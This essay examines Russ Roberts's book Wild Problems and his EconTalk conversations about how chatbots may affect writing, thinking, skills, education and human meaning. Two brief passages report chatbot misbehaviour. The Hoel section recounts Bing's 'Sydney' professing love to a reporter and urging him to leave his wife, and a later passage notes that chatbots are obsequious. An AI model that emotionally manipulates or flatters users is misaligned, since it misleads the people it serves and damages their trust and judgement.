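# Russ Roberts on AI, human meaning and what chatbots do to writing and thinking

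## Russ Roberts, EconTalk and the book Wild Problems

Russ Roberts is an economist, the president of Shalem College in Jerusalem and the host of EconTalk, a weekly interview podcast that began in 2006. Since early 2023 he has been asking guests whether chatbots will weaken people's skills, curiosity and writing, and what will give life meaning if machines do more of the work. Some of that unease appears earlier in *Wild Problems: A Guide to the Decisions That Define Us*, his 2022 book about marriage, children and careers, which came out shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

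A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that converses in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write. The training also takes a good deal of human input, as ACOUP's *Collections* (2023) notes.

Public argument about AI often concerns existential risk, the danger that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) describes an EconTalk episode in which the economist Tyler Cowen told Roberts that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need a more convincing case. Worries about skill and meaning would remain even if everyone agreed that AI was safe, because people might still lose the ability, and perhaps the desire, to do what a machine does for them. The philosopher Jacob Howland discussed that possibility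 with Roberts in EconTalk's episode on intellectual atrophy and curiosity.

### From Chicago economics to EconTalk

Roberts earned a doctorate at the University of Chicago. According to Munger's (2023) review of *Wild Problems*, he studied there under Gary Becker, the economist who applied cost-benefit analysis to marriage and the family. His website lists later teaching posts at George Mason, Washington University in St. Louis, Rochester, Stanford and UCLA. He has also written three novels that teach economics and a book on Adam Smith. With the filmmaker John Papola, he made two rap videos on the ideas of John Maynard Keynes and F. A. Hayek, which have had more than twelve million views.

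The first episode of EconTalk, in March 2006, was a conversation with Don Cox of Boston College about parenting. Milton Friedman appeared twice. The archive now holds over 1,000 episodes. In 2026 the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre where Roberts is a visiting fellow, began co-producing the show and making video versions. Munger, a political economist and one of its most frequent guests, put the audience in 2023 at 50,000 regular listeners or more, with some episodes passing 120,000.

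Roberts recorded episode 1000, released on 2 June 2025, without a guest and answered questions from listeners and ChatGPT. According to the episode summary (EconTalk, 2025), he explained why he now converses with guests instead of debating them, even when he disagrees, and why the show is no longer mainly about economics. Roberts may therefore not share a guest's view even if he barely challenges it.

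His listeners' interests seem to have shifted with his. The lower half of their ten favourite episodes of 2025, which Roberts read out on EconTalk (2026), had one episode on tariffs, alongside others on walking, hospitality and the music of John Lennon and Paul McCartney. In autumn 2026 EconTalk was still running episodes on Chinese imports and public choice, but it also featured a rabbi on Tolstoy's "The Death of Ivan Ilyich", a psychologist on habits and a journalist on the decline of reading.

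Munger teased Roberts about this when he interviewed him about the book on Roberts's own show. Speaking as the Roberts of about 1992, he asked, "Do you remember exactly when you stopped being an economist?"

### Tame problems and wild ones

*Wild Problems* begins with a friend telling Roberts on a walk that he and his wife have listed the arguments for and against having a child and still cannot decide (Roberts, 2023; Portuguese edition, *Problemas Indomáveis*). Roberts explains that the list did not help because drawbacks such as nappies, school fees, fewer holidays and less time to work are easy to write down in advance, while the benefits are hard for a childless person to picture. The drawbacks therefore dominate. Yet many parents, including Roberts, would say that their children are central to who they are.

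Roberts calls a problem tame when it has a clear goal and a method that reliably reaches it. Tame problems include getting from New York to Chicago, making an omelette, extending a phone's battery life and landing on the moon. Wild problems include wanting to go to Chicago in the first place, choosing a career or a spouse, and raising a child. They have no tested recipe, what worked for one person may fail for another, and, in the book's words, "the path we choose defines who we are and who we might become."

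Whether a problem is wild or tame doesn't depend on its difficulty. Munger's example is a student with offers from two graduate schools, who could settle the wild problem of which to attend by tossing a coin. Moving there is a tame problem, but it takes far more effort and can't be done with a coin toss. Munger also complains that Roberts only really defines tame problems and treats wild ones as whatever remains. The complaint is fair, and defining wild problems this way makes the boundary depend on what methods exist at the time.

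### Where Darwin's calculation stops

Roberts's main example is Charles Darwin, who in 1838, at 29, wrote out the arguments for and against marrying. The Darwin Correspondence Project prints the notes in full. Darwin's reasons to marry were children, a constant companion ("better than a dog anyhow"), a home with someone to look after it, and music and conversation. His reasons not to marry were the loss of freedom to go where he liked, the loss of the "conversation of clever men at clubs", the expense and anxiety of children, less money for books and no reading in the evenings. He noted the loss of time on both sides.

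Benjamin Franklin had proposed a way to turn such a list into an answer. In 1772 he advised the chemist Joseph Priestley, who was weighing a job offer, to list the pros and cons in two columns over several days and estimate the weight of each entry. Priestley should then cross out entries of equal weight on opposite sides, such as one pro against one con or three against two, and see which column had something left. Franklin called this moral or prudential algebra. Economists now do something similar with expected utility. They list the possible outcomes of each choice, multiply the probability of each by a score for how good it would be, add up the products and pick the choice with the highest total.

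Darwin could have tried it, but he would have struggled to fill in the scores. Petrovich (2023), a statistician who reviewed the book, calls this the imagination problem: Darwin had never been married, and facts about other people's marriages could mislead him about his own. In his entries on children, for example, he hoped they would care for him when he was old and otherwise foresaw mostly expense and anxiety.

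Even with a perfect imagination, he would have faced what Roberts calls the vampire problem, which comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul and her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). In Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience*, the listener gets one chance to become a modern vampire that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Vampires are immortal, fast and strong. The listener's friends and relations have all accepted the offer and say it is fabulous, but they now have vampires' tastes. Someone who finds the idea revolting might love being a vampire, because the change would remove the revulsion, and it can't be reversed. Roberts asks whether the self who chooses or the self who will live with the choice should count when the two disagree.

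Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose Darwin the bachelor, foreseeing everything accurately, scores married life at 4 and single life at 6. He should stay single, by a margin of 2. Ten years into a marriage, the same man might score married life at 8 and single life at 3, and conclude that he was right to marry, by a margin of 5. Both calculations are correct, and averaging the scores doesn't help because Darwin would not know how much weight to give each self.

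Roberts considers choosing a spouse a wild problem, although mathematicians have solved a version of it, the "secretary problem", which he considers tame. In that puzzle, candidates arrive one at a time in random order, and the chooser cannot go back to anyone already rejected. The chooser has the best chance of ending up with the top candidate by rejecting roughly the first 37% and then taking the next one who beats them all. This solution assumes that candidates can be ranked from best to worst, which means reducing each person to a single number, and Roberts does not think that "best" means much when applied to a husband or wife.

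Beneath the advantages of marrying, Darwin wrote that it was intolerable to think of spending his life "like a neuter bee, working, working, & nothing after all". He pictured a wife on a sofa by a good fire and, without adding up his columns, concluded "Marry-Mary-Marry Q.E.D." He proposed to his cousin Emma Wedgwood that November, and they married in January 1839.

### Flourishing above the tally

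Roberts thinks the list also left out the most important consideration. He calls it flourishing, which means living a full and worthy life rather than having the largest sum of pleasant moments. The idea is close to the Greek *eudaimonia*. Petrovich quotes Roberts describing flourishing as "living and acting with integrity, virtue, purpose, meaning, dignity, and autonomy". Roberts calls the habit of counting only daily pleasures and pains "narrow utilitarianism".

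An economist can count meaning as one more source of satisfaction and add it to the rest. In Pino (2023), *Russ Roberts Says There's More to Life Than Maximizing Utility*, an interview with the journalist Dominic Pino, Roberts says he used to do this in his own academic work. He now thinks economists who do so are "kind of fooling" themselves about having made progress. As a religious Jew, he gives a tenth of his income to charity because he believes he is supposed to, though he would rather have the money. He thinks that saying he enjoys keeping the obligation confuses two different kinds of enjoyment. His argument does not refute the economist's model, which can account for any motive once someone has acted on it, but it does suggest that the model offers little guidance to someone who has yet to act.

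Roberts's own move to Jerusalem is the book's test case. According to Sivers's notes on *Wild Problems*, Roberts says that on narrow utilitarian grounds only a fool would have accepted the job at Shalem, and that several friends and relatives told him to refuse. He accepted because it felt like a calling, and because turning it down would have betrayed something deep in him. He adds that he would have said no if his wife had been against it. That is slightly at odds with the book's advice, "Don't make trade-offs when it comes to your essence," since he was evidently prepared to make one for the sake of his marriage.

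### Does other people's experience count for nothing?

Data may still help with wild problems. Millions of people have married, had children or changed careers, and researchers have asked many of them how it went. A bachelor who has no particular reason to think he is unusual might do better to trust the average result of several thousand marriages than his own guess about how his would go.

Roberts answers that a choice should be judged by whether it will be good for "the actual you and not some average experienced by others". Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, illustrates the reasoning with an imaginary survey in which childless people in their thirties are happier than parents of the same age. The respondents may have been reporting their mood that day or judging their whole lives. Some of the childless may be happy because they can go skiing, which is irrelevant to a reader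 who does not ski. A survey of grandparents might find the opposite. The vampire problem is a further difficulty, because even if every parent surveyed agreed, their answers would reflect tastes that parenthood had already changed.

This is a good argument against letting a survey make the decision, but a weaker one against consulting a survey, and Roberts does not entirely avoid such evidence himself. When he replies to his friend's list by saying that parents find their children central to their lives, he is passing on testimony from people who have already made the change, like that of Paul's vampires. He also advises people to gather evidence first hand by visiting a place before moving there and trying things, then dropping what does not suit them. These points do not refute his more modest claim to Pino that data are "not that helpful" in these decisions and can deceive people who are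 careless with them. But his flatter statement in the book, that such decisions cannot be made with data at all, goes too far.

*The Economics of Life*, a review in Law & Liberty, called the argument common sense and asked who these narrow utilitarians were supposed to be. Roberts can point to some. He once asked about 120 high-school students of advanced economics what to do with a lost wallet if nobody had seen them pick it up. Almost all answered that, according to economics, they should keep the money.

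### What the book has to do with AI

When Roberts promoted the book in 2022, he contrasted the problems it addresses with those that recommendation apps can solve. In *Wild Problems* (2022), on his website, Roberts grants that algorithms tell people how to beat the traffic, what to read and even whom to date, "often with great results", then turns to the choices that calculation cannot settle. According to the notes to EconTalk's *Russ Roberts and Mike Munger on Wild Problems* (2022), Waze and Google Maps can find the best route, but no app can determine whether the trip is worth making.

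Other people connected the book to chatbots. Petrovich opens his review with ChatGPT and recommends the book as a corrective to the excitement about it. The Federalist Radio Hour, a podcast, called its interview with Roberts *Making Human Decisions In The Age Of AI*, but the programme's description mentions only the book, so the title is poor evidence that Roberts connected the two. Teppo Felin, a guest on EconTalk, came close to the book's theme when he argued that an AI adviser would have told the Wright brothers not to bother, since all the evidence indicated that human flight was impossible.

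Anything further is inference, though the book gives it some support. Roberts counted writing *Hamlet* as a wild problem because no recipe or algorithm for it exists. Chatbots can now write plays on request, though not *Hamlet*, so the line between tame and wild problems looks less settled for writing than it did in 2022. The line has moved less for marriage, because a chatbot could draw up Darwin's lists for and against marriage in seconds, but he would still have had to decide whose scores to use.

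In the passage most relevant to writing, late in the book, Roberts observes that poets, novelists and composers find out what they are making as they make it. If the same is true of students writing essays, those who have a chatbot write the draft save some work but may never find out what they think.

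## 2023: the first conversations after ChatGPT

### Ian Leslie and the formulaic human

ChatGPT had been public for less than six weeks when EconTalk released an interview with the British author Ian Leslie on 9 January 2023. According to Gapingvoid (2023), a company blog, Roberts had wanted to talk to Leslie about *The Struggle To Be Human*, an essay Leslie wrote soon after the chatbot came out. In it, Leslie was less impressed by how human ChatGPT sounded than by how easy people had made themselves to imitate. He thought that songs, films, student essays and political arguments had become more formulaic, so a program good at formulas could pass for a person.

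Most of Leslie's evidence comes from pop music. Many older songs have a bridge, a passage that differs from the verses and choruses and often moves into a new key. In "Every Breath You Take" by The Police, the verses repeat the same chords while the singer holds himself back, and the key changes when he admits that he is lost. Leslie's chart of how common key changes have been shows a rise after 1963, which he attributes to the Beatles, a dip in the late 1970s, a recovery in the 1980s and 1990s, and then a collapse. Bridges have nearly vanished too. Sting, who sang "Every Breath You Take", regrets this. He says "the bridge is therapy", and that a song without one offers no way out of the trouble it describes.

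Leslie gives several causes. Hip-hop puts its complexity into rhythm and sound, so it has less need of new keys. Recording software shows a song as a stack of tracks, which encourages writers to think about which layer to add rather than where the song should go next. Streaming is another cause, because Spotify's software promotes songs similar to those that hold listeners' attention, and musicians respond by writing shorter songs that reach the chorus sooner.

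Only streaming really fits his claim that people are making themselves machine-like. A rapper who never changes key may be doing something intricate that a count of key changes misses. Leslie half admits another flaw in the count. Part of the rise in the 1980s and 1990s came from what he calls the "gearshift", the easy trick of moving the whole song up a semitone near the end. When songwriters stopped doing that, they gave up a formula, but on the chart it looks like a loss of variety.

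Leslie's evidence from film is weaker. He uses the journalist Derek Thompson's comparison of the ten biggest films at the American box office in 2019 and 2022. Each list had two Marvel sequels, a Batman spin-off, a reboot of a 1990s blockbuster and at least one animated sequel. Studios now use data to choose talent and judge storylines, and Leslie thinks that even a skilful franchise can convey only so much of human experience. But a box-office list covers only the films that sold best, and Leslie had just seen *Aftersun*, a small drama he calls one of the most deeply human films he has ever watched.

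Leslie's criticism of schooling is more convincing. He takes it from John Warner, an American author and educator, who says that schools have replaced writing with rules for "good writing". Students learn a five-paragraph template, approved transitions and even the correct number of sentences in a paragraph, but they never have to work out how to build an argument. Leslie quotes the philosopher Zena Hitz: "The problem is we stopped caring whether our students could think." In Leslie's view, ChatGPT could match these students because it also knew form without grasping content. An academic who posted its essay on measuring poverty found it impressive, but much like the work of students improvising without preparation.

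If schools reward form, a machine that has mastered form will get good marks, regardless of what has happened to pop music. But Leslie does not show that student writing has got worse, and the five-paragraph essay is decades older than Spotify, so it doesn't fit well with a story of recent decline. According to the summary of EconTalk's *Ian Leslie on Being Human in the Age of AI* (2023), he and Roberts discussed the broader complaint that education wears down the mind's rougher but more interesting edges.

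Leslie thought a first draft was usually "bullshit" anyway, and that a machine that produced one quickly could help people reach better ideas sooner, if they wanted better ideas. His advice was to "strive to be difficult to model", which meant taking seriously what no one can measure (as *Wild Problems* also advises) and developing a voice. He called ChatGPT's voice "by definition generic" and contrasted it with Bob Dylan's, which fitted no template for success.

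### Roberts on authorship and mattering

In the same months, Roberts hosted several EconTalk episodes on whether AI could wipe out humanity, with guests including the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Tyler Cowen. In the Hoel episode, recorded on 6 March 2023, Roberts congratulated Hoel on being the first person to alarm him about AI. The two also talked a good deal about writing.

Hoel's comments to Roberts make "by definition generic" hard to accept. Hoel agreed that ChatGPT used a lot of filler, but said its makers had conditioned it to be as little crazy as possible. Microsoft had just released a chatbot in its search engine Bing that showed what such a model could be like with less of that conditioning. It called itself Sydney, and in a long exchange with a *New York Times* reporter it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations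 and stopped the chatbot from discussing itself, which Hoel thought made it saner and less useful. So some of the blandness Leslie heard was a company's choice. Leslie could reply that Sydney was just following a different formula, and Roberts did think the transcript read like a horror script.

Roberts had wondered whether the reporter had made up Sydney's answers, and he called that suspicion the highest compliment to the machine. He had also seen someone on Twitter post a long poem on a controversial subject and credit it to ChatGPT. Roberts was sure the person had written it and did not want to own it. People could now pass off a machine's work as their own, or the reverse, and he saw no "stamp of authorship" left that a reader could trust. Hoel said he would not be shocked if, within five years, 95% of writing on the internet were junk from language models. Roberts already received emails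 from strangers offering articles for his website, though he writes all the articles there himself, and he expected a machine to be making the offers before long.

Leslie had worried that writers would lose their individual voices. Talking with Hoel, Roberts worried about the reader, who may enjoy an essay and still want to know whether anyone meant it. He did not bring up fading skills in that conversation.

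Roberts brought up meaning only briefly. He doubted that anyone could halt AI research because, he said, people have other drives besides spreading their genes. They want to understand the world, and "we want to matter". He did not point out that the drive to understand produces machines that may frustrate the drive to matter. Near the end he turned to people who regard AI as the next stage of humanity, built from human words, music and art. He said that he takes the idea of God seriously and believes human beings have a special role in the world, and that he does not see being supplanted by something "better" as a goal.

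Hoel then described a future in which nobody dies but people still lose something. He said that everyone knows somebody cleverer, but everyone also has things they are good at or contribute, which give them a sense of worth. Nobody knows, he said, what it would be like to live beside machines that surpass people at everything, including sympathetic conversation. He did not think the old fears about automation were comparable, because earlier machines had surpassed people in strength and dexterity, whereas humans had conquered the world through intelligence.

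That explains how humans came to dominate other animals, but it doesn't show that a person's worth depends on being better than a machine at something. Many people feel that they matter to their children even though other people are better parents. The kind of special role Roberts believes in doesn't have to go to the most intelligent candidate either. He could have said so, but he ended the episode a couple of minutes later without addressing the point.

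### Howland's path from leisure to lost liberty

Jacob Howland, whose conversation with Roberts came out on 26 June, came closer to the worry about skills. He was provost of the University of Austin from 2022 to 2025 and before that a professor at the University of Tulsa, according to *Potent Stuff* (2026), Zukunft Denken's notes to a later podcast interview with him.

In the early 1900s, the American writer Henry Adams worried about how fast railways, the telegraph and eventually aeroplanes were changing society. AI is moving faster than anything Adams knew, according to the summary of EconTalk's *Jacob Howland on the Hidden Human Costs of AI* (2023). Howland argued that too much leisure is at best a mixed blessing and that technology can lead to intellectual atrophy. His biggest concern was that people who outsource their tasks and thinking to machines will eventually surrender their liberty.

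Adams's example gives mixed support to the argument about speed. The changes he feared did arrive, but the century after him also brought mass secondary schooling and far more universities. That does not prove AI will turn out as well, but speed alone is not enough reason to think it won't.

The claim about leisure assumes that AI will give people more of it. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk he gave at 64, Cowen says he thinks total leisure will probably rise in the long run. For now, he is working much harder because AI lets him earn so much more from an extra hour of work, and he says that at 18 he would feel he had to work hard to avoid falling behind. There is also an old argument that thought requires leisure, and the word "school" comes from the Greek word for leisure. But Howland's argument doesn't need the claim about leisure, because a consultant who works seventy hours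 a week and has a chatbot do all the reasoning is as exposed to atrophy as someone at leisure.

The argument centres on atrophy, and others were making the same point that summer. Plough's *What Problem Does ChatGPT Solve?* (2023), an essay published eleven days after Howland's episode, warned that human creativity and intelligence would atrophy if people used AI to avoid the effort of exercising them. The obvious reply is that earlier technologies raised similar worries. Calculators left many adults slow at long division, but mathematics carried on. Search engines gave people less reason to memorise facts, and the journalist Nicholas Carr was asking whether Google was making them stupid long before ChatGPT. Fire is an older example, and involved a trade-off few people would reverse. MacLean notes in *Not Letting AI Master Us* that scholars believe cooking made human digestion more efficient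 and brains bigger, and bodies weaker as a result.

These cases show that losing one ability can free people to develop a better one. They offer only limited reassurance about chatbots, because the older tools left so much for the user to do. Someone with a calculator must still decide what to multiply and notice when the answer is absurd, and someone with a search engine must still read and compare the pages it finds. A chatbot can choose the method, do the reading and write up the result, so it is harder to name the better skill its user will practise instead.

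One candidate is asking good questions. Roberts and Howland discussed what AI in education would do to curiosity. An instant answer might end a child's interest in a subject early, or it might lead to twenty more questions that the child would have been embarrassed to ask a teacher. Of the steps in Howland's argument, this is the one where AI could most easily have the opposite effect. The Plough essay describes writing queries as the last job left to a decadent humanity, and presents that as some comfort because "asking questions is work".

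The last step, from atrophy to lost liberty, needs the most support. People already depend on surgeons and pilots whose work they could not do, and they are not less free for it, because they can get a second opinion or decline to fly. People who could no longer do a task without a chatbot would lose their liberty only if they also became unable to judge the result or unwilling to refuse it. That seems far-fetched for most tasks. It is easier to imagine with forming political opinions or choosing what to want, because the task is itself judgement, and a person who has handed it over has nothing left with which to check the answer. MacLean reached a similar conclusion in discussing fire, writing that the greatest threat of such a technology is to a species' freedom, ahead of its wealth or power.

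Roberts also gave his listeners a different view from Howland's. Two episodes later, according to Liberty Fund's listing, he interviewed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on why AI will save the world.

### What kind of smart?

The day after Howland's episode came out, Roberts interviewed Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a detailed newsletter on AI. He asked Mowshowitz in what sense a chatbot is "smart". Roberts admitted that he did not think to use one, so his doubts at this stage were partly an outsider's.

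Roberts had been considering the question since March. With Hoel, he had explained a language model by imagining a request for a poem about love. In his account, the program writes "love is a", looks through millions of sentences for what usually follows, and sometimes picks a less common word, such as "game" or "form of war", so that the result feels thoughtful. He called this a slightly smarter version of the replies that Gmail suggests, which he usually ignored. He then suggested that people might write the same way. Beethoven, he said, always knew what note should come next, and "that's all we do, maybe, when we write".

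Hoel corrected the account of how the program works. It uses a vast network of connections, which its makers adjust repeatedly until it predicts text well, rather than searching a table of sentences. He compared the process to alien surgeons trying to teach a child mathematics without explaining anything. The child gets half the answers right on a test, and the surgeons rewire the child's brain until the score is perfect. The child then scores 80% on a new test with unfamiliar questions, which shows that the child has learned something general, though the surgeons cannot say what.

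Leslie thought the machine had form without content. Hoel disagreed, arguing in effect that nobody can get far with form alone, because a program has to understand something of human motives to continue a story well. He saw no difference between acting intelligently and being intelligent. He said a town on a film set is fake because nobody can spend the night in its hotel (Roberts added that there is nothing behind the saloon door), but a correct answer to an exam question is still correct when a machine gives it. Roberts took a middle position. He thought it was wrong to dismiss the program because it only completes text, and equally wrong to conclude that it must be like a brain because brains may do something similar.

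Roberts raised with Mowshowitz the question of why wisdom rarely sinks in when somebody simply tells it to you, which exam scores do not settle. A chatbot can supply proverbs fluently, but if the difficulty lies in the listener, that won't help much.

The other was a test of whether a chatbot could be creative enough to produce a new metaphor, one that changes how a person sees the world. This is hard, partly because an unexpected phrase can still be very old. In his own example from March, "love is a form of war" is a less predictable ending than "love is a game", but Ovid was calling lovers soldiers two thousand years ago. Nearly all human writers would fail the test, so failing it wouldn't set a chatbot apart from them. Each reader also has to judge the result personally, since a comparison that transforms one person's view may not affect another's.

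In one of his essays, Hoel imagined the other human species that once shared the planet sitting around a campfire and inviting *Homo sapiens* to join them, because the newcomer had better tools and might be useful. Roberts told Hoel that the scene made the hair on the back of his neck stand up, and that he began to take the more analytical arguments seriously only after reading it.

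## 2025 and 2026: reading, writing and college when a chatbot can do the work

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, thinks fears about AI are mostly fears of losing human agency, the power to direct one's own life. He told Fortune (2025) that this was true of fears about killer robots, lost jobs and lost privacy. In his book *Superagency*, he argues that AI will increase human agency. On Marketplace (2025) he defined the title as the extra agency people get when technology gives them "new superpowers", especially when millions of people get them. He made this argument to Roberts on 27 January 2025, in EconTalk's *Why AI Is Good for Humans (with Reid Hoffman)* (2025), and predicted a bright future for people who remake the world using AI.

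A student with a chatbot can write a passable essay on almost anything, which is a gain by Hoffman's definition. Jacob Howland's 2023 warning was about what people can still do and judge without the machine. Both can be right, since a student can do more with a chatbot and still write and reason poorly without one.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) that conveniences soon turn into needs, so that people suffer more from losing them than they enjoyed having them. In EconTalk's *Leon Kass on the Wisdom of Rousseau* (16 June 2025), Roberts and the author and teacher Leon Kass spent the episode closely reading a few paragraphs of Rousseau and asking whether technology liberates people or enslaves them.

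Five weeks later, on 21 July, the journalist James Marriott defended reading books in an age of scrolling and AI summaries on the show. According to Liberty Fund, he described giving up his smartphone to regain his attention and recommended keeping both a paper book and a Kindle on the go. The next guest, the educator Doug Lemov, talked about students who finish high school without reading a whole book.

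### A third of the course for AI

Cowen gave a lecture on AI and higher education in January 2026 at the University of Austin, which posted it as *Tyler Cowen is bullish on AI education* (2026). Roberts liked the lecture enough to build an episode around it. They recorded the conversation on 24 February, and it came out in the week of 30 March, when the Hoover Institution newsletter *Why Tyler Cowen Isn’t Worried About AI* (2026) announced it. It was Cowen's twentieth appearance on the show.

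Cowen told Roberts on EconTalk (2026) that colleges should spend a third of all course time teaching students to use AI, because almost every job will require it and most schools don't formally teach it. He didn't think other subjects would lose much, because a student who learns to question a chatbot about the *Odyssey* is also learning the *Odyssey*. The main obstacle, he said, was that professors don't know how to use AI. Students had probably been using it to cheat, so he suggested that perhaps they could teach the professors.

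Roberts doubted that there was so much to learn. When he reads the *Odyssey*, he finds a chatbot most useful for listing the characters, with their main traits and the page where each first appears. Older readers may not think of that, but he expected everyone to have worked out such tricks within a year or two. Cowen agreed that people would soon learn to prompt well, but he thought it was harder to know what to ask, such as whether the poem was composed orally, what people used for money, or what part oxen played in the economy. Such questions may come easily to someone who has done over a thousand interviews, but other people have to learn to ask them.

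Roberts called this a great observation, and it is the best argument for the proposal. It also makes the proposal less radical, because a decent literature seminar already teaches students to ask good questions about Homer. Much of Cowen's third could be ordinary teaching with a chatbot added.

Later in the conversation Roberts gave another reason for caution, though he didn't apply it to Cowen's plan. People used to tell him that Shalem should require coding because so much of the modern world depended on it. He now thinks that was probably bad advice.

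### Writing alone in a locked room

Roberts said that his ability to think comes largely from his ability to write, and that he can't treat the two as separate skills. Cowen is the same. He said that he doesn't get ideas in the shower, as other people do, and has to write or talk to someone in order to think. He would therefore keep teaching students to write unaided, even though most of them may never need to do it after college. They will still need to think, and he called writing "a great path to thinking".

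So the two men share the premise behind Roberts's worry but differ over how easily a college can act on it. Cowen considers the cheating problem "much overrated", because colleges could deal with it if they wanted to. He would have each student produce 2 or 3% of their written work in a locked room. If that work was dramatically worse than the rest, someone would call the student in for a chat. Cowen would make students in doubtful cases write more of their essays in the locked room, but he wouldn't expel anyone or put a note on their record that might keep them from getting a job, since some people get nervous in that setting.

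He called this a sampling problem, and the sample would be small, because a student who writes a hundred papers over a degree would write two or three of them under supervision. Those would probably be worse than the others even for an honest student, who would have limited time and no second draft. The scheme would expose a student who can barely write, but it would probably miss a decent writer who has a chatbot polish everything. It might be more useful as a check on skill atrophy, because supervised work would show what students can still do by themselves.

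Roberts wanted to know what counts as cheating. At one extreme is the writer who doesn't use AI at all, which is how Cowen writes his columns. Roberts doesn't use it for writing either, but he attributed that to being old and set in his ways. At the other extreme is someone who asks Claude for a 750-word article on AI and employment and gets a perfect one. Roberts was more interested in the cases in between, such as a student who feels that a draft is disorganised and asks the chatbot to reorganise it, or who asks it to find and fix an awkward sentence.

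Cowen answered by dividing assignments into two kinds. Students must use AI for some, as they do in his class on the history of economic thought, and he marks that work to a higher standard. They write the rest alone.

That spares teachers from ruling on every case, but it doesn't settle which kinds of help leave a student worse off. If Roberts is right about writing, a student who has a chatbot reorganise a draft loses a lot, because much of the thinking in an essay goes into deciding what follows from what. Having it fix a sentence seems less harmful, but a sentence is sometimes awkward because its author hasn't worked out what it means.

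Cowen was also dismissive of the chatbots that several companies are adapting to lead students through a problem instead of giving the answer right away. He expects few of these products to succeed, because people will keep using the ordinary chatbot they know. If he is right, students will do much of their learning with a tool that answers as soon as they ask, and trials of AI tutoring suggest that this matters.

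### The *Iliad* after a war

Cowen also proposed a trial in which each student could take one class taught by AI, once a year or even once in a whole degree, and see what they thought of it. The University of Austin is small and offers about 30 classes a semester, none of them on Tudor England. When he asked the students there who wanted one, seven or eight raised their hands. Under his plan, the AI would draw up a reading list, set quizzes and mark the papers. A human coach, who need not know much about the Tudors, would help at the start and could certify the result. Cowen prefers a more radical version, in which the student simply talks to one AI for about fifteen weeks and a different AI grades the conversation.

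He presented the trial to Roberts as an idea of Adam Smith's, who wanted teachers to compete for students. On this view, students will stop taking an AI class if it lacks warmth or depth and those things matter. But enrolment measures what students like, so it can't show whether Roberts is right to worry that people will choose the easier route and lose something they don't notice. Cowen's experiment in his own class has a similar gap. He had his students teach themselves David Ricardo's economic model with AI, and planned to teach them the same model in person later on the day of the recording. He asked them to compare the two in their heads, and they would never have to report the result.

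Roberts replied by describing how Shalem teaches. He likes to say that students come there "not to study something, but to become something". First-year students spend most of their time in groups of 25 or fewer, struggling together with books by authors such as Plato and Aristotle. He had very little of that as an undergraduate. The closest he came was a graduate school study group, where four students argued over problem sets that had no clear answers. He thought people absorbed wisdom and common sense from the process itself, and he doubted that AI could provide that.

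His best example was the *Iliad*, a poem about wrath, vengeance and bloodshed that some of his students are reading after coming back from war. Roberts said that fifteen weeks alone with a machine would not be the same as reading the poem with others who have also been through war. A better chatbot would not change this, because what those students offer one another depends on their having been to war themselves.

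Cowen didn't dispute it. He said a college could require groups for topics that need them, and that the *Iliad* might well be one, "especially in Israel". He thought the group could finish the poem in six weeks and go on to another text about war, since the *Iliad* doesn't need a fifteen-week course. Roberts agreed that the fifteen-week course was weird.

He also granted that a coach might be cheaper than someone with a doctorate in classics and wouldn't insist on teaching a pet theory of the *Iliad*. He had tried the chatbot as a tutor and found it extraordinary. He could tell it to treat him like a high-school student, ask for three examples, or say that he still didn't get it, and it never grew tired or bored. He thought this would work best for conveying information, but he was less sure that anyone could keep it up for a whole term or would know what to talk about.

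Roberts's own study group supports Cowen's case at least as much as his, because it had no instructor. It is an argument for studying with other students, which Cowen's plan can keep, rather than for professors, whom the plan mostly removes. Roberts did ask how a coach could match a great teacher when four people who had been reading the *Odyssey* alone came back together. Cowen suggested that the students help with each other's papers, that the AI listen to their discussion and correct factual errors, and that they ask it what Russ Roberts would say. These are useful, but none of them is the main thing a good seminar teacher does, which is to notice that an answer came too easily and ask the next question.

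Cowen twice challenged Roberts, a college president, to let his students try one AI class. Roberts called the vision very appealing but never said yes or no. He pointed out that presidents can't do whatever they want, and he asked Cowen to imagine founding a college instead.

### Leisure, flattery and the pleasure of using it

Roberts said he was "a little worried about a lot of leisure", as Howland had been. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that his generation's grandchildren would be far richer and would work far less. Roberts said Keynes was right about the money, but that people still work very hard. Cowen accepted that extra free time is bad for some people, as the pandemic showed, but thought that anyone who wanted to work would have more projects to run than ever.

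Roberts and Cowen came closest to a real dispute over the phrase "better off". Cowen had argued that if AI produces more goods and services, it is hard for most people to end up worse off. Roberts answered that people also care about things other than goods, and that work is a source of meaning. Cowen said that jobs would become less routine, and Roberts hoped so. Cowen then admitted he worried that many people may prefer routine jobs.

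Near the end Roberts returned to the subject, saying that for many people a pleasant job with decent pay isn't enough, because they like to aspire and to imagine something more interesting around the corner. Cowen had already recommended what the economist Luis Garicano calls "messy jobs", which mix many tasks and involve solving problems with (and caused by) other people. He now added that advisers should start by changing their own lives, and said that he had taken on more travel and meetings. By May, according to Fortune (2026), he had shifted two-thirds of his time away from writing and towards work such as mentoring and public speaking. This answer suits Cowen, who told Roberts that if anyone can reallocate their energies at any moment, it is the two of them.

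Roberts and Cowen disagreed briefly about flattery. Cowen thinks AI will soon interview job candidates better than most people do, and will certify what students know far better than grades can. Roberts objected that chatbots are "awfully obsequious". Cowen said users can change that very easily, and that his AI courses would show them how. An examiner would surely make the change, but a student who enjoys hearing that an essay is brilliant has less reason to.

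Roberts said on EconTalk that he loves using AI himself, partly because it is fun to see that it can do what he asks at all. That was why a post by the economist Noah Smith, a past guest, had stayed with him. As Roberts recalled it, Smith got the same kind of pleasure from AI that he once got from social media, before he found out that social media was ruining the country. Roberts asked Cowen whether he was confident that people would be happy in the world they were now entering.

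Cowen wouldn't commit to the word "confident". He said that people generally don't love change and that many disliked the industrial revolution at the time, but that it was basically the best thing that ever happened to humans. When Roberts suggested he meant having more stuff, Cowen said he also meant creativity, opportunity, human rights and the liberation of women. He put the correlation between income per head and such gains at about 0.95.

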